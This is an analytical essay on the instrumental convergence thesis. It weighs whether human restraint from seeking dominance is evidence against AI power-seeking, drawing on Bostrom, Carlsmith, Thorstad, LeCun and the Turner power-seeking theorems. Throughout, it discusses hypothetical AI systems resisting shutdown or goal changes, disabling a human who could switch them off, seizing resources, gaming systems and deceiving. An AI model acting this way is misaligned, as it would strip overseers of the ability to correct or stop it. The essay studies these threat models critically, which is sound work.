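# Human restraint from power-seeking as evidence against instrumental convergence in AI

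## What instrumental convergence claims

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with widely different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying in existence, gathering resources and gaining power, because those means help with almost any goal. The thesis underlies much of the worry that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems might take control away from humanity. Some critics respond that most people pursue their goals capably enough without trying to dominate anyone. The strength of this objection depends on which version of the thesis is meant, because defenders have used the name for several different claims.

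An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to file one for its own sake, but people who want to raise children and people who want to climb mountains both do, because not filing causes trouble that would interfere with either goal. Someone could therefore predict that a taxpayer will file a return without knowing the taxpayer's final goals.

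### From almost any goal to power

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the reasoning its first influential form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He explained it most plainly in a talk on the paper, whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it is built from neural networks or theorem provers. In his example, a robot whose goal is to play chess can't play while it is switched off, so it will act to prevent anyone from switching it off. It will also resist having its goal changed to include checkers, because it would then play less chess. Almost any goal is also easier to achieve with more space, time, energy and matter. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that the robot could use money for chess books and tutors, and that nothing in its goal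 counts against robbing a bank to get it.

The argument does not depend on the goal being chess. Omohundro calls the resulting tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He thought designers could and should counteract them by building in cooperative goals and by setting up laws and enforcement for machines. Bostrom accepts the underlying idea but dislikes the word, since a "drive" sounds like an inner urge that willpower may or may not resist. Filing taxes can be an important goal, for example, but we wouldn't normally say that someone has a drive to do it.

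The reasoning assumes that such systems will come to behave as maximizers of expected utility, as if they scored every outcome and picked the action with the best average score. Omohundro argues that they will, because anything else wastes resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) defends the thesis using the same assumption, but doubts that arguments like Omohundro's establish the assumption.

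Bostrom named the thesis and gave it the wording that most later authors quote. He writes that several things are convergent in the sense that having them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations, and infers that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He discusses self-preservation, the preservation of one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. An agent whose goal lies some way in the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Resources matter because, given mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose. Bostrom observes that people accumulate wealth largely for status, mates and influence, but he rejects the conclusion that a machine outside human society would therefore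 stop at a modest level. Even a system that wanted only to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to count the paperclips again and again, as long as acquiring them had no downside and it had nothing better to do.

That proviso is important, and Bostrom states others like it. Agents may find that more resources are not worth the effort and resources needed to get them if they have no easy way to do so or if they face competitors of similar strength. His claim therefore covers "a wide range of situations", not all of them.

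### Power and dominance

These founding papers hardly mention power. Tarsney points out that later writers introduced it as a category that covers most of the items on the lists, since an agent must exist to influence anything, and money, information and intelligence all widen what it can bring about. Power in this sense is the ability to bring about a range of outcomes that one might want. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, and says that "options-seeking" might be the less misleading term.

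When power is defined this broadly, it is close to a truism that power is useful. Carlsmith writes that power helps with objectives "almost by definition". In a passage Tarsney quotes, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that if power only means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrifice, the thesis is easy to establish and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that an agent that values power instrumentally may give something up or take risks to get it, and that a willingness to take such risks is worth knowing about in advance.

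The truism does not extend to power over others. Someone who learns to drive or recovers from a long illness gains power in the wide sense without gaining control over anyone. Dominance is a narrower kind of power, held over other people or agents whether or not they agree. Takeover is narrower still, meaning control over humanity as a whole against its will. Dominance can be a means to power in the wide sense, but it is only one of many, and it often takes a lot of effort and resources because the dominated resist and someone has to watch them. So even if almost any agent has a use for more options, it doesn't follow that almost any agent has a use for dominating others.

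Seeking power unlawfully is different from dominating people. An embezzler gains money unlawfully without dominating anyone, while a prison governor lawfully dominates inmates. Omohundro's restatement deliberately groups lawful and unlawful means together, whether or not they involve domination. If others have resources, he writes, systems will be motivated to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". A robot whose only goal is chess would be indifferent to these distinctions and would choose a method by what each would require and how likely it was to succeed. He compares the robot to a human sociopath fixated on chess, and adds that laws and their enforcement usually keep human sociopaths from doing harm. An agent with richer goals could care about the distinctions, and Carlsmith notes in a footnote that an agent's objectives can themselves determine which ways of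 seeking power are acceptable.

### Three claims of increasing strength

Bostrom's statement moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will probably do, and the word that joins the two halves is "implying". The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the statement apart at that word and then adds a claim which he thinks the argument for catastrophe requires. His definitions speak of "several values" at once. With power as the value in question, they come to this:

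1. Goal Realization: power would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and in a wide range of situations.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

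Money shows how these claims differ. It helps with nearly everything people want to do, so Goal Realization holds about as securely for money as for anything. Goal Pursuit is a stronger claim because it concerns what agents, who have many goals at once, will actually do. A monk under a vow of poverty could feed more of the hungry if he were rich, but he still does not try to become rich. For most people, though, Goal Pursuit is also true of money. Thorstad notes that he very much hopes to receive his monthly pay, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Hardly anyone pursues money or any other form of power to the point of seeking permanent control over the world. Thorstad attributes this partly to the poor prospects of success and partly to the fact that most people find the idea of ruling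 the world unappealing.

He introduces the bank robbery to show that Goal Realization does not imply Goal Pursuit, but the example seems better suited to the next step. A person who takes a salary and doesn't rob the bank is still pursuing money, but has ruled out certain ways of getting it and stopped at a certain amount. So we can accept both of the first two claims about a good and still know very little about how far anyone will go to get it.

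Goal Pursuit could be true even if Goal Realization were false, because many agents could happen to want power for its own sake. The claims build on each other only in an argument that moves from the usefulness of power to its pursuit and then to catastrophe, which is how defenders of the thesis generally argue. Each step requires a further assumption about the agents. The first assumes that their other goals do not hold them back from pursuing power, and the second that nothing holds them back even when doing so would disempower humanity.

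### Carlsmith's formulation and the argument for catastrophe

Carlsmith restricts the thesis to AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Their model represents the effects of gaining or keeping power over people well enough that they could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if they tried to prevent their own shutdown. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans ahead but lacks the third property because it models only the game.

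The system must also be misaligned, meaning it has goals its designers did not intend and would not want. A trading program that moves money into its own account is misaligned, whereas one that loses money by misjudging a share price is only incompetent. Carlsmith claims that if a system of this kind plans in pursuit of misaligned goals and understands its strategic situation, we should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways too, on at least some of the inputs it could physically receive.

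The
 words "at least some" make the claim weaker than it looks, because a single possible situation in which the system would seek power is enough to satisfy it, even if the system never meets that situation. Carlsmith accordingly says that behaviour on the inputs a system does receive is what ultimately matters. He also presents the claim as an empirical one, which could turn out false. He imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a fault in its objectives, sends electricity to town A but not to town B in certain storms. This system is misaligned and perhaps very harmful, but it is not seeking power. It would be if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted the engineers who came to disconnect it. Training might produce systems that never consider plans of that sort. Carlsmith doubts that this would be easy, because the system would have to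 ignore one class of useful plans while relying for all its other planning on a model that shows those plans to be useful. But he also names this part of his argument as one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

Carlsmith offers only slight evidence from actual systems. When OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide and seek in a simulated world, it rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them. Both teams learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock ramps away before the seekers could reach them. So training can lead agents to acquire and hold resources without directly rewarding them for it. Carlsmith is unsure how much the agents planned, and nobody had tried to train the behaviour out of them.

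In the larger argument for catastrophic risk the thesis is one support among several. Carlsmith's version has six premises:

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build systems of the kind he describes.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that do not seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but look attractive to deploy anyway.
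4. Some deployed systems will seek power with very large effects, of the order of a trillion dollars' worth of damage.
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Instrumental convergence bears on the third and fourth premises. Carlsmith put the probability of the whole sequence at about 5 per cent in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent a year later. Even if the thesis is true, the catastrophe might not follow, for instance if developers could reliably train the tendency away. Bostrom's companion thesis, orthogonality, is relevant to how far they can count on doing so. According to this thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent system will not necessarily care about human welfare or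 be averse to power.

It therefore matters which of Thorstad's claims an objection targets. If Goal Realization were false, agents would have no instrumental reason to seek power, but people who decline to seize power are poor evidence against that claim, just as an honest bank clerk is poor evidence that money is useless. An objection to Goal Pursuit would undercut the inference that agents will seek power because it is useful. An objection to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit alone would still allow for many agents that seek some power, and an agent that seeks only to avoid correction or get more computing time can do serious damage.

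Thorstad believes that the argument for catastrophe fails without the third claim, and he is plainly right if the danger is a single system trying to take over the world. But Carlsmith's fifth premise concerns the combined effect of many systems seeking power. If many systems each took somewhat more power than their designers intended, humanity could in principle lose control even though none of them had set out to take it. The observation that few agents want to rule the world does not apply to that case.

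## The argument from human restraint

Critics who cite human restraint usually do so in a few sentences, as one of many reasons not to fear an AI takeover. Between them, they make at least three different arguments, which weaken the instrumental convergence thesis to different degrees.

### From an idle roommate to world domination

The programmer Maciej Ceglowski gave an early version of this argument in *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk responding to Bostrom's book of the same name. He said that his roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, did nothing but lie around, smoke cannabis and play World of Warcraft. Ceglowski concludes that an AI might do very little, and that we shouldn't assume any intelligent agent will want to improve itself, let alone conquer the galaxy, to achieve its goals better.

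The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a more general argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), part of which he adapted for Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes, adding that no law of complex systems turns intelligent agents into conquerors. He thinks that in human brains reasoning comes together with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources, though more so in some people than in others. He comes closer to citing human restraint in an earlier essay, *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), where he remarks that many forecasters never consider that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. The remark is a sweeping generalization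 about women, but it does imply that many capable people lack that desire.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argue that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. They say the people who seek positions of power are "rarely the smartest among us". They also cite Asian elephants, whose females live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The two sexes are presumably about equally intelligent, so something else must explain the difference, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone. They attribute the human urge to dominate to natural selection, which AI systems have not gone through.

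LeCun has repeated the point many times since. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 interview, he denied that intelligence correlates with wanting to take over, and said the most intelligent people are not the ones who want to lead ("quite the opposite, mostly"). Business Insider reported that he told the Financial Times that if the smartest people wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful, but they were neither. According to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he wrote on social media that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss, and that engineers will design AI to be like a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member".

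In 2026, Thorstad used the observation in a more careful argument. He cites most people's lack of interest in ruling the world to show how strong a claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is, and then asks its defenders for an equally strong argument. He does not infer that AI systems will share this lack of interest.

### One capable agent without the drive

The existence form of the objection needs only one counterexample. If every sufficiently intelligent agent sought dominance, Ceglowski's roommate would have sought it. He did not, so the universal claim is false. The inference is valid, and it refutes the idea that a wish to rule comes with high intelligence. Some prominent people may hold that idea; LeCun attributes it to his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

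None of Thorstad's three claims is universal, however. They concern what agents are likely to do, across a wide range of goals or of agents, so the roommate refutes none of them. Omohundro's phrase "universal drives" is more vulnerable to the counterexample, but he allowed that other goals could counteract the drives. Besides, someone who wants to play World of Warcraft all day needs a room, electricity and a subscription, and would presumably object to an eviction. Much of the game consists of gathering gold and equipment for one's character. The roommate had no use for power beyond that, so he wanted some power, but not much. Ceglowski's imaginary AI also exercises power, since it gets its brownies by using superhuman persuasion on people.

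Pinker's version has a different problem, because Bostrom's orthogonality thesis already grants that intelligence does not determine what an agent wants. (Ceglowski rejects the thesis because he thinks complex minds are likely to have complex motivations.) Bostrom and Pinker disagree about whether an agent must want dominance for its own sake before it will pursue it.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online exchange in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell pressed this point against LeCun and Zador in response to their article. He describes a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human will switch the robot off before it succeeds with probability *p*, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the robot leaves the button alone, it delivers the coffee with probability 1 −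 *p*. If it presses the button, it delivers the coffee for certain. Pressing is therefore the best policy for any *p* above zero, so an agent may have a reason to dominate even if it has no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power.

LeCun replied that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones, arguing that otherwise we could not explain why non-social animals such as orangutans do not dominate each other. This is a better argument than the appeal to a missing instinct. It grants that power would be useful but denies that agents will therefore pursue it, so it rejects the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit. But the example is weak. Orangutans live largely alone and have little to gain from ruling one another. When they do have something to gain, they compete for it, and LeCun and Zador mention in their own article that males occasionally fight over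 females.

The AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, complained in a review of the exchange that everyone in it had missed the question. He thought they should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, given the real world and our beliefs about the agent's possible objectives, or how likely a system is to learn to seek power. One idle genius provides very little evidence about either probability, but many unambitious people might provide more.

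### Most capable people

The frequency form infers something about most AI systems from something about most people. None of the critics has written it out in full, but four premises seem to be needed:

1. People are goal-directed: they have aims and choose means to them.
2. Most capable people do not seek dominance.
3. They hold back because of what they want, and not only because of what they can get.
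4. What holds of people in this respect holds of capable, goal-directed AI systems too.

It would follow that most such AI systems will probably not seek dominance.

The first premise makes people relevant, since the thesis concerns agents with goals. The second is harder to support than LeCun's remarks suggest. The premise is about how common the desire to dominate is, but LeCun speaks mostly of whether that desire correlates with intelligence. Suppose nine people in ten wanted to dominate others, regardless of how intelligent they were. The correlation would be zero, as LeCun says, but the premise would be false. Even if the smartest people want power less than everyone else does, they might still want a good deal of it. Thorstad's remark that hardly anyone seeks global power does address how common the desire is, but he offers it as common knowledge and cites no data.

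LeCun does not really rely on the fourth premise. He expects AI systems to resemble the unambitious colleague because engineers will make them so. In the 2019 debate he argued that this will be much easier than governing people, because society can only influence people from outside, through education and laws, while engineers can change a machine's objective directly. If he is right, the human case only illustrates that great ability and a lack of ambition can go together, and the confidence in AI comes from a prediction about engineering. The number of unambitious scientists will not reassure critics who doubt that prediction. The frequency form is an independent reason for optimism only if it is evidence about capable agents whose makers did not get exactly the goals they wanted.

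If all four premises were true, they would undercut Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since an agent that does not seek dominance over anyone will not seek it over everyone. They would not undercut Goal Realization, because power can be useful to people who never seek it. Nor would they undercut Goal Pursuit, as long as "power" is used in the wide sense that includes a degree or a savings account. Goal Pursuit would fail only if we replaced "power" with "dominance".

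In an interview for TIME in early 2024, the journalist Billy Perrigo raised a different kind of objection with LeCun. LeCun had repeated his claim that the smartest people do not want to dominate others, and Perrigo answered that the people who do want to dominate are the ones who end up in power. LeCun replied that many brilliant problem-solvers, himself included, have "no desire to be anyone's boss". This does not answer Perrigo, who had not denied that such people exist. Perrigo's objection is compatible with all four premises, but it makes the conclusion less reassuring. If one AI system in a thousand sought dominance and companies were running a million systems, a thousand would be seeking it. Even though most systems would not seek dominance, some of those thousand might achieve it, depending partly on the other 999,000.

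### History as a counterexample

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has argued about AI takeover in several forum debates, thinks human history undermines one argument sometimes made for instrumental convergence, that powerful agents who do not fully share your values will have an instrumental reason to take the world from you by force. He argues that almost no two people fully share their values, so if this reasoning were sound, history would record far more violent seizures of power than it does. In his view, bargaining usually serves such agents better than fighting.

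This "proves too much" form has an advantage over the frequency form because it doesn't need the fourth premise. The principle is supposed to hold for agents in general, so if it fails for people, it is false as stated, however little AI systems resemble us. A defender can save the principle by narrowing it, for example to agents strong enough to win easily. Bostrom had in effect already done this when he made an exception for agents facing competitors of similar strength. The narrower principle does not predict constant violence among people, who are roughly equal in strength, so history no longer counts against it. But this would still be a gain for Barnett, because a difference in values would no longer be enough to predict a takeover. Someone would also have to show that the AI systems will be strong enough to win easily.

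A weakness of the argument is that nobody has said how much violence the principle predicts. History includes a great many conquests, coups and civil wars, so the claim that the principle predicts "far more than we observe" means little without a specific rate.

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, draws a narrower and perhaps more useful comparison to principal–agent problems, in which a person who is supposed to serve someone else's interests serves their own (Crawford 2023). These problems are common, but they take forms such as politicians taking bribes, doctors prescribing needless procedures, lawyers over-billing and scientists faking data. None of these people is trying to take over the world. The comparison is apt because AI systems will also act on other people's behalf, often with goals that differ somewhat from their employers'. Crawford expects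 sufficiently intelligent systems to have some of the same faults, including gaming the system and deceiving others for advantage. He therefore accepts a modest version of Goal Pursuit and objects only to the extrapolation from petty misconduct to catastrophe.

Barnett's argument likewise does not challenge Goal Realization or most of Goal Pursuit. It challenges the inference that agents will pursue power by force because power is useful, and through that inference Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. But it challenges that claim only in part, because Thorstad's definition of it does not mention violence. Barnett himself takes seriously the possibility that AI systems will lawfully accumulate nearly all the world's wealth, though he finds this much less alarming than a violent takeover. Depending on what the AI systems did with that wealth, humanity might be left with very little power, and the rarity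 of violent seizures in history would be no evidence against such an outcome.

### Indifference, prudence and scruple

People hold back from dominance for different reasons, though the result looks the same from the outside. Some are indifferent to dominance, like a mathematician who turns down the headship of her department because she would rather prove theorems. Others are prudent and judge that the attempt would fail or do them too much harm. A general might want to rule his country but expect the other generals to have him shot if he tried. Still others have a scruple about the means. A campaign manager may badly want her candidate to win and know that she could forge a few thousand ballots without anyone noticing, but still refuse to do it.

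The third premise of the frequency form excludes restraint due to prudence alone, because such restraint can end when circumstances change. The ambitious general will act if the other generals lose their troops. Nothing comparable would change the mathematician's mind, and the campaign manager already had her opportunity. The systems that worry Bostrom and Carlsmith could take power with little effort and a good chance of success, so human prudence is little evidence of how they would behave. It may be better evidence about weaker systems, which would also have reason to fear failure.

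If the thesis is true, we should also expect prudence from an agent that weighs its chances. Zador's objection to Russell's coffee robot was that attacking humans would invite retaliation. We can add this to the toy problem by supposing that retaliation stops the robot with probability *q* if it presses the button. The robot then succeeds with probability 1 − *q* if it presses and 1 − *p* if it doesn't, so it presses only when *q* is smaller than *p*. It will behave well only while people can retaliate. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, since it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things we are trying to avoid.

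Scruples are a more robust restraint than prudence because they can hold even when an attempt to gain power would be safe. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank is an example. But the example carries over to AI only if the AI also has scruples, and a misaligned system may lack them. We can therefore conclude from human scruples that an agent can see how power would be useful and still decline it, but not what an agent without scruples would do.

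The objection is strongest if people show restraint because they are indifferent to dominance, both as a means and for its own sake. LeCun says that he has no desire to be anyone's boss, yet he served for years as Facebook's director of AI research. These are consistent, because people often accept authority that they would not have sought for its own sake when it lets them do something else they care about. LeCun's staff had agreed to his authority, so it was not dominance, but people could also want dominance as a means. The mathematician is therefore indifferent in the relevant sense only if ruling over others would help too little with her theorems to be worth the effort.

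The critics give mixed explanations of human restraint. In the 2019 debate, LeCun said that laws give people instrumental goals such as not stealing, because they want to avoid punishment, and that the desire for social acceptance has a similar effect. That explanation is mostly prudence, and it is hard to reconcile with his claim that intelligent people lack the desire to dominate. Thorstad mentions both the expectation of failure and the lack of appeal. Pinker discusses governments in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, observing that rich democracies could long ago have installed cameras in every bar and bedroom. He thinks they have not because they lack "the will and the means" to impose such surveillance on people used to saying what they like. This explanation combines prudence, since governments lack the means, with a lack of will that could reflect indifference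 or scruple.

A person can have all three reasons at once, and any one of them would be enough to restrain her. We therefore cannot infer from her restraint in ordinary life which reason is responsible, or whether she would still hold back if one of them went away. Better evidence would come from people who could easily have gained dominance.

### Whether intelligence brings power

Another argument resembles LeCun's but concerns what intelligent agents can get rather than what they want. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made it in a May 2026 essay. In a conversation, he had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and the other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had more or less defined intelligence as power. If intelligence instead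 means facility with abstract concepts, he argued, the most powerful people do not have the most of it, and "physicists are not running the world".

Patel thinks that power comes largely from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and that government gives him a great deal of authority. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, although a country with many people like him could build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the ordinary capitalist way, and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world. He accepts that AI can seek power, since someone could build Trump's skills and drives into a digital mind, but he claims that training systems to be good at tasks such as coding does little to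 make them powerful.

All three of Thorstad's claims could be true even if Patel is right, because agents can seek power even if they are bad at getting it. Patel's argument is about whether they would succeed, so it bears on Carlsmith's premise that power-seeking will grow until it disempowers humanity. One reader replied that intelligence can still strongly influence who gets power, even though other traits, such as charisma, risk tolerance and the desire for power, also matter. That seems right, and it makes Patel's examples less reassuring about a system that has those traits as well as intelligence.

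The two arguments also conflict. LeCun infers from Einstein's lack of wealth and power that Einstein did not want to dominate anyone. That inference works only if someone so intelligent could easily have gained power. If Patel is right that scientific brilliance does little to bring power, Einstein would probably have lacked it whatever he wanted, so his example is no evidence of indifference.

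## What the thesis predicts about agents in people's position

People's restraint counts against instrumental convergence only if the thesis predicts that they would behave differently. Bostrom's wording leaves this unclear, because "a wide range" of goals could mean half of them or nearly all. Several researchers have since tried to replace such phrases with mathematics. Their results give some reason to expect that people will stay alive and keep their options open, which most people do, but much less reason to expect that they will try to dominate anyone.

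### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known theorem of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves through a Markov decision process, a finite set of states with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent receives when it visits that state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is close to 0, the agent cares about little beyond the next step, and if it is close to 1, the distant future matters almost as much as the present. The agent always acts optimally for its reward function.

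The power of a state is, roughly, the best that an agent starting there could achieve, averaged over many reward functions:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, *V*(*s*) is the largest discounted total the agent can collect from *s* onwards, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its power is the average reward there, 1/2. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it likes better has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two such random numbers. This is power in the wide sense, and the formula has no term for control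 over anyone else.

A toy case shows why keeping options open tends to be the best choice. An agent can "stop", which leads to one final outcome, or "continue", which lets it pick any one of *k* others. If we assign rewards at random, each of the *k* + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be the best one, and *k* of them are available only by continuing. Continuing is therefore best with probability *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 2/3 for *k* = 2 and 9/10 for *k* = 9. This holds even if the agent doesn't value choice for its own sake.

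The theorem does not need a random draw. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. With *k* = 2 and rewards of 3, 2 and 1, there are six arrangements. "Stop" gets the 3 in two of them, and an outcome reached by continuing gets it in the other four. In general, they pair each arrangement that makes stopping best with one that makes continuing best, by swapping the reward for stopping with the reward for one of the other outcomes. So at least as many arrangements favour continuing as favour stopping, which is all that "most reward functions" means in the theorem. The same argument works whenever one action gives access to a copy of everything available through the other.

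Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, which makes it much like "stop". Turner and colleagues show that, for agents that care about their average reward over an unlimited future, most reward functions favour avoiding such a state when the agent has several other states to settle in. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions would have the player avoid the ghosts, although few resemble the game's real scoring. But a completely impatient agent (γ = 0) considers only the next state, and if rewards are random, it is as likely to move to a state with few options as to one with many.

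Even within the model, heading for the more powerful state is sometimes the wrong choice for most agents. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average, so a state that is very valuable under a few reward functions can have high power even if another state is better under most of them. The human case may well be similar. If a few people would gain enormously from ruling a country and everyone else would rather not rule, ruling could have a high average value and still be the wrong choice for most people.

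### What the theorem says about one person

If a baker can keep working, which leaves nine futures open to her, or retire, which leaves one, the toy case gives a figure of 9/10 for working. That is the chance that working would be best for someone whose goals we know nothing about, not the chance that this baker will keep working. If she wants above all to spend her days with her grandchildren, and can do that only by retiring, she will retire, however many other futures she gives up. Her retirement wouldn't be evidence against the theorem, which allows that retiring is best for one goal in ten.

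A thousand bakers would be a better test only if their goals were independent random draws. They aren't, because people share a biology and often an upbringing. If nearly all the bakers retired, we would learn that bakers tend to want the same thing. Human behaviour can't refute the theorem, which is mathematical, but it can refute the assumption that some real group of agents has goals like the shuffled ones.

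The prediction becomes even less clear when the choice is about dominance. Suppose an ordinary life leaves a person *k* outcomes to choose from, and ruling over others leaves *m* different ones. With random rewards, ruling is best with probability *m*/(*k* + *m*). If ruling offers thirty outcomes and ordinary life offers ten, that is 3/4. But rulers also give things up, such as what Tarsney calls "a quiet, carefree, private life". If ordinary life offers nine outcomes and ruling only three, the probability is 1/4, and the same reasoning predicts restraint. We can't tell which figure is closer to the truth without a way to count the outcomes on each side. Both figures also ignore the risk that an attempt to rule will fail, which is very high for most people.

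### From staying alive to disempowering others

Thorstad objects that the theorem supports, at most, the claim that an agent whose plans would disempower humanity would resist shutdown. The argument for catastrophe requires a different claim, that the agent would have such plans in the first place, and the theorem does not show this. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they present this as an extrapolation and say they do not yet formally understand when or why power-seeking, in their sense, disempowers others.

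Thorstad considers two ways of filling the gap. The first is to argue that an agent can keep its options open only by taking as many resources as possible and stopping humans from interfering. He answers that an agent could value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. Disempowering humans might also close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The second is to argue that anything that seeks power in the theorem's sense is dangerous. But power in that sense is only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want one in order to "benefit humanity, drink green tea, or save the whales".

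This objection deprives defenders of the thesis of a proof and critics of a counterexample. Almost everyone avoids death and seeks some power in the wide sense, as the proven part of the theory would suggest. Their lack of interest in dominance is evidence, at most, against the conjecture about other agents.

### Counting outcomes and counting goals

Thorstad next objects to the counting itself. He imagines that designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move among freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless activity, such as counting sheep. If, in the toy case, "stop" now leads to a choice of eight dream states and "continue" still leads to two outcomes, the probability that continuing is best falls from 2/3 to 2/10. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would then choose to go to Dreamland.

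If defenders accept this result, the danger seems easy to fix, because designers could offer their systems a Dreamland. If they reply that a clever agent would see little difference between ways of counting sheep, they give up the method of counting outcomes that made shutdown look unattractive. The reply seems right, but we then need to know which outcomes an agent values alike before we can count them, and that is already a fact about the agent's goals. The figures for ordinary life and ruling have the same problem, since a president's life could contain three outcomes or three hundred, depending on how finely we describe it.

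His last objection is that an agent pursues the goals it has, not shuffled versions of them. Suppose Thorstad can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the values would make robbery the better choice, but it is hardly luck that he doesn't have the swapped values. He then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign the four values, 18 make some crime the best choice, as in the toy case with *k* = 3, but passers-by are not three times as likely to commit a crime against an old lady as to help her.

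Human restraint shows that people's goals are very far from a random sample of possible goals, so something must have selected them, whether evolution, upbringing or moral learning. It is still disputed whether training selects the goals of AI systems in a similar way.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some of the shuffled reward functions may be likelier than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good one, but they reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of his paper, answers that this difficulty "must be argued for, not assumed". A theorem that leaves out designers shows at most that they should use some judgement. He also objects that reinforcement learning, the framework behind these models, is commonly used to represent animal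 thinking but captures only a small part of human thinking. If so, the models are a poor guide to people, whatever we conclude about machines.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli show that agents need not be optimal, only "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing their goal can redirect what they do. Turner has since called the original theorem's picture of reward unrealistic, because reward functions are not goals and trained systems are not optimal. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered only goals that fit an agent's training. According to Clark's summary in *The Veto Variable* (2026), they argue that an agent that learns one of these goals will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

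That is the closest thing to a reply to Thorstad, since it leaves out goals that the agent could not have learned. But it is an argument, not an experiment, and it assumes that the agent acquires some goal of this kind. It also concerns only shutdown, so it does not show that an agent that tries to stay on would also disempower others. Clark, who defends a version of convergence, accepts that theorems about most goals are not "facts about any fixed agent".

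### Biases, not guarantees

Even if an agent's goals were random, its tendency to seek power might be weak. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants, for the sake of argument, that we should treat her desires as a random draw from all possible desires. He counts an act as convergent if Sia is more likely to choose it than she would be by picking at random from her options. Even by this low standard, he finds only three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, that preserve her current desires, and that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or cognitive enhancement.

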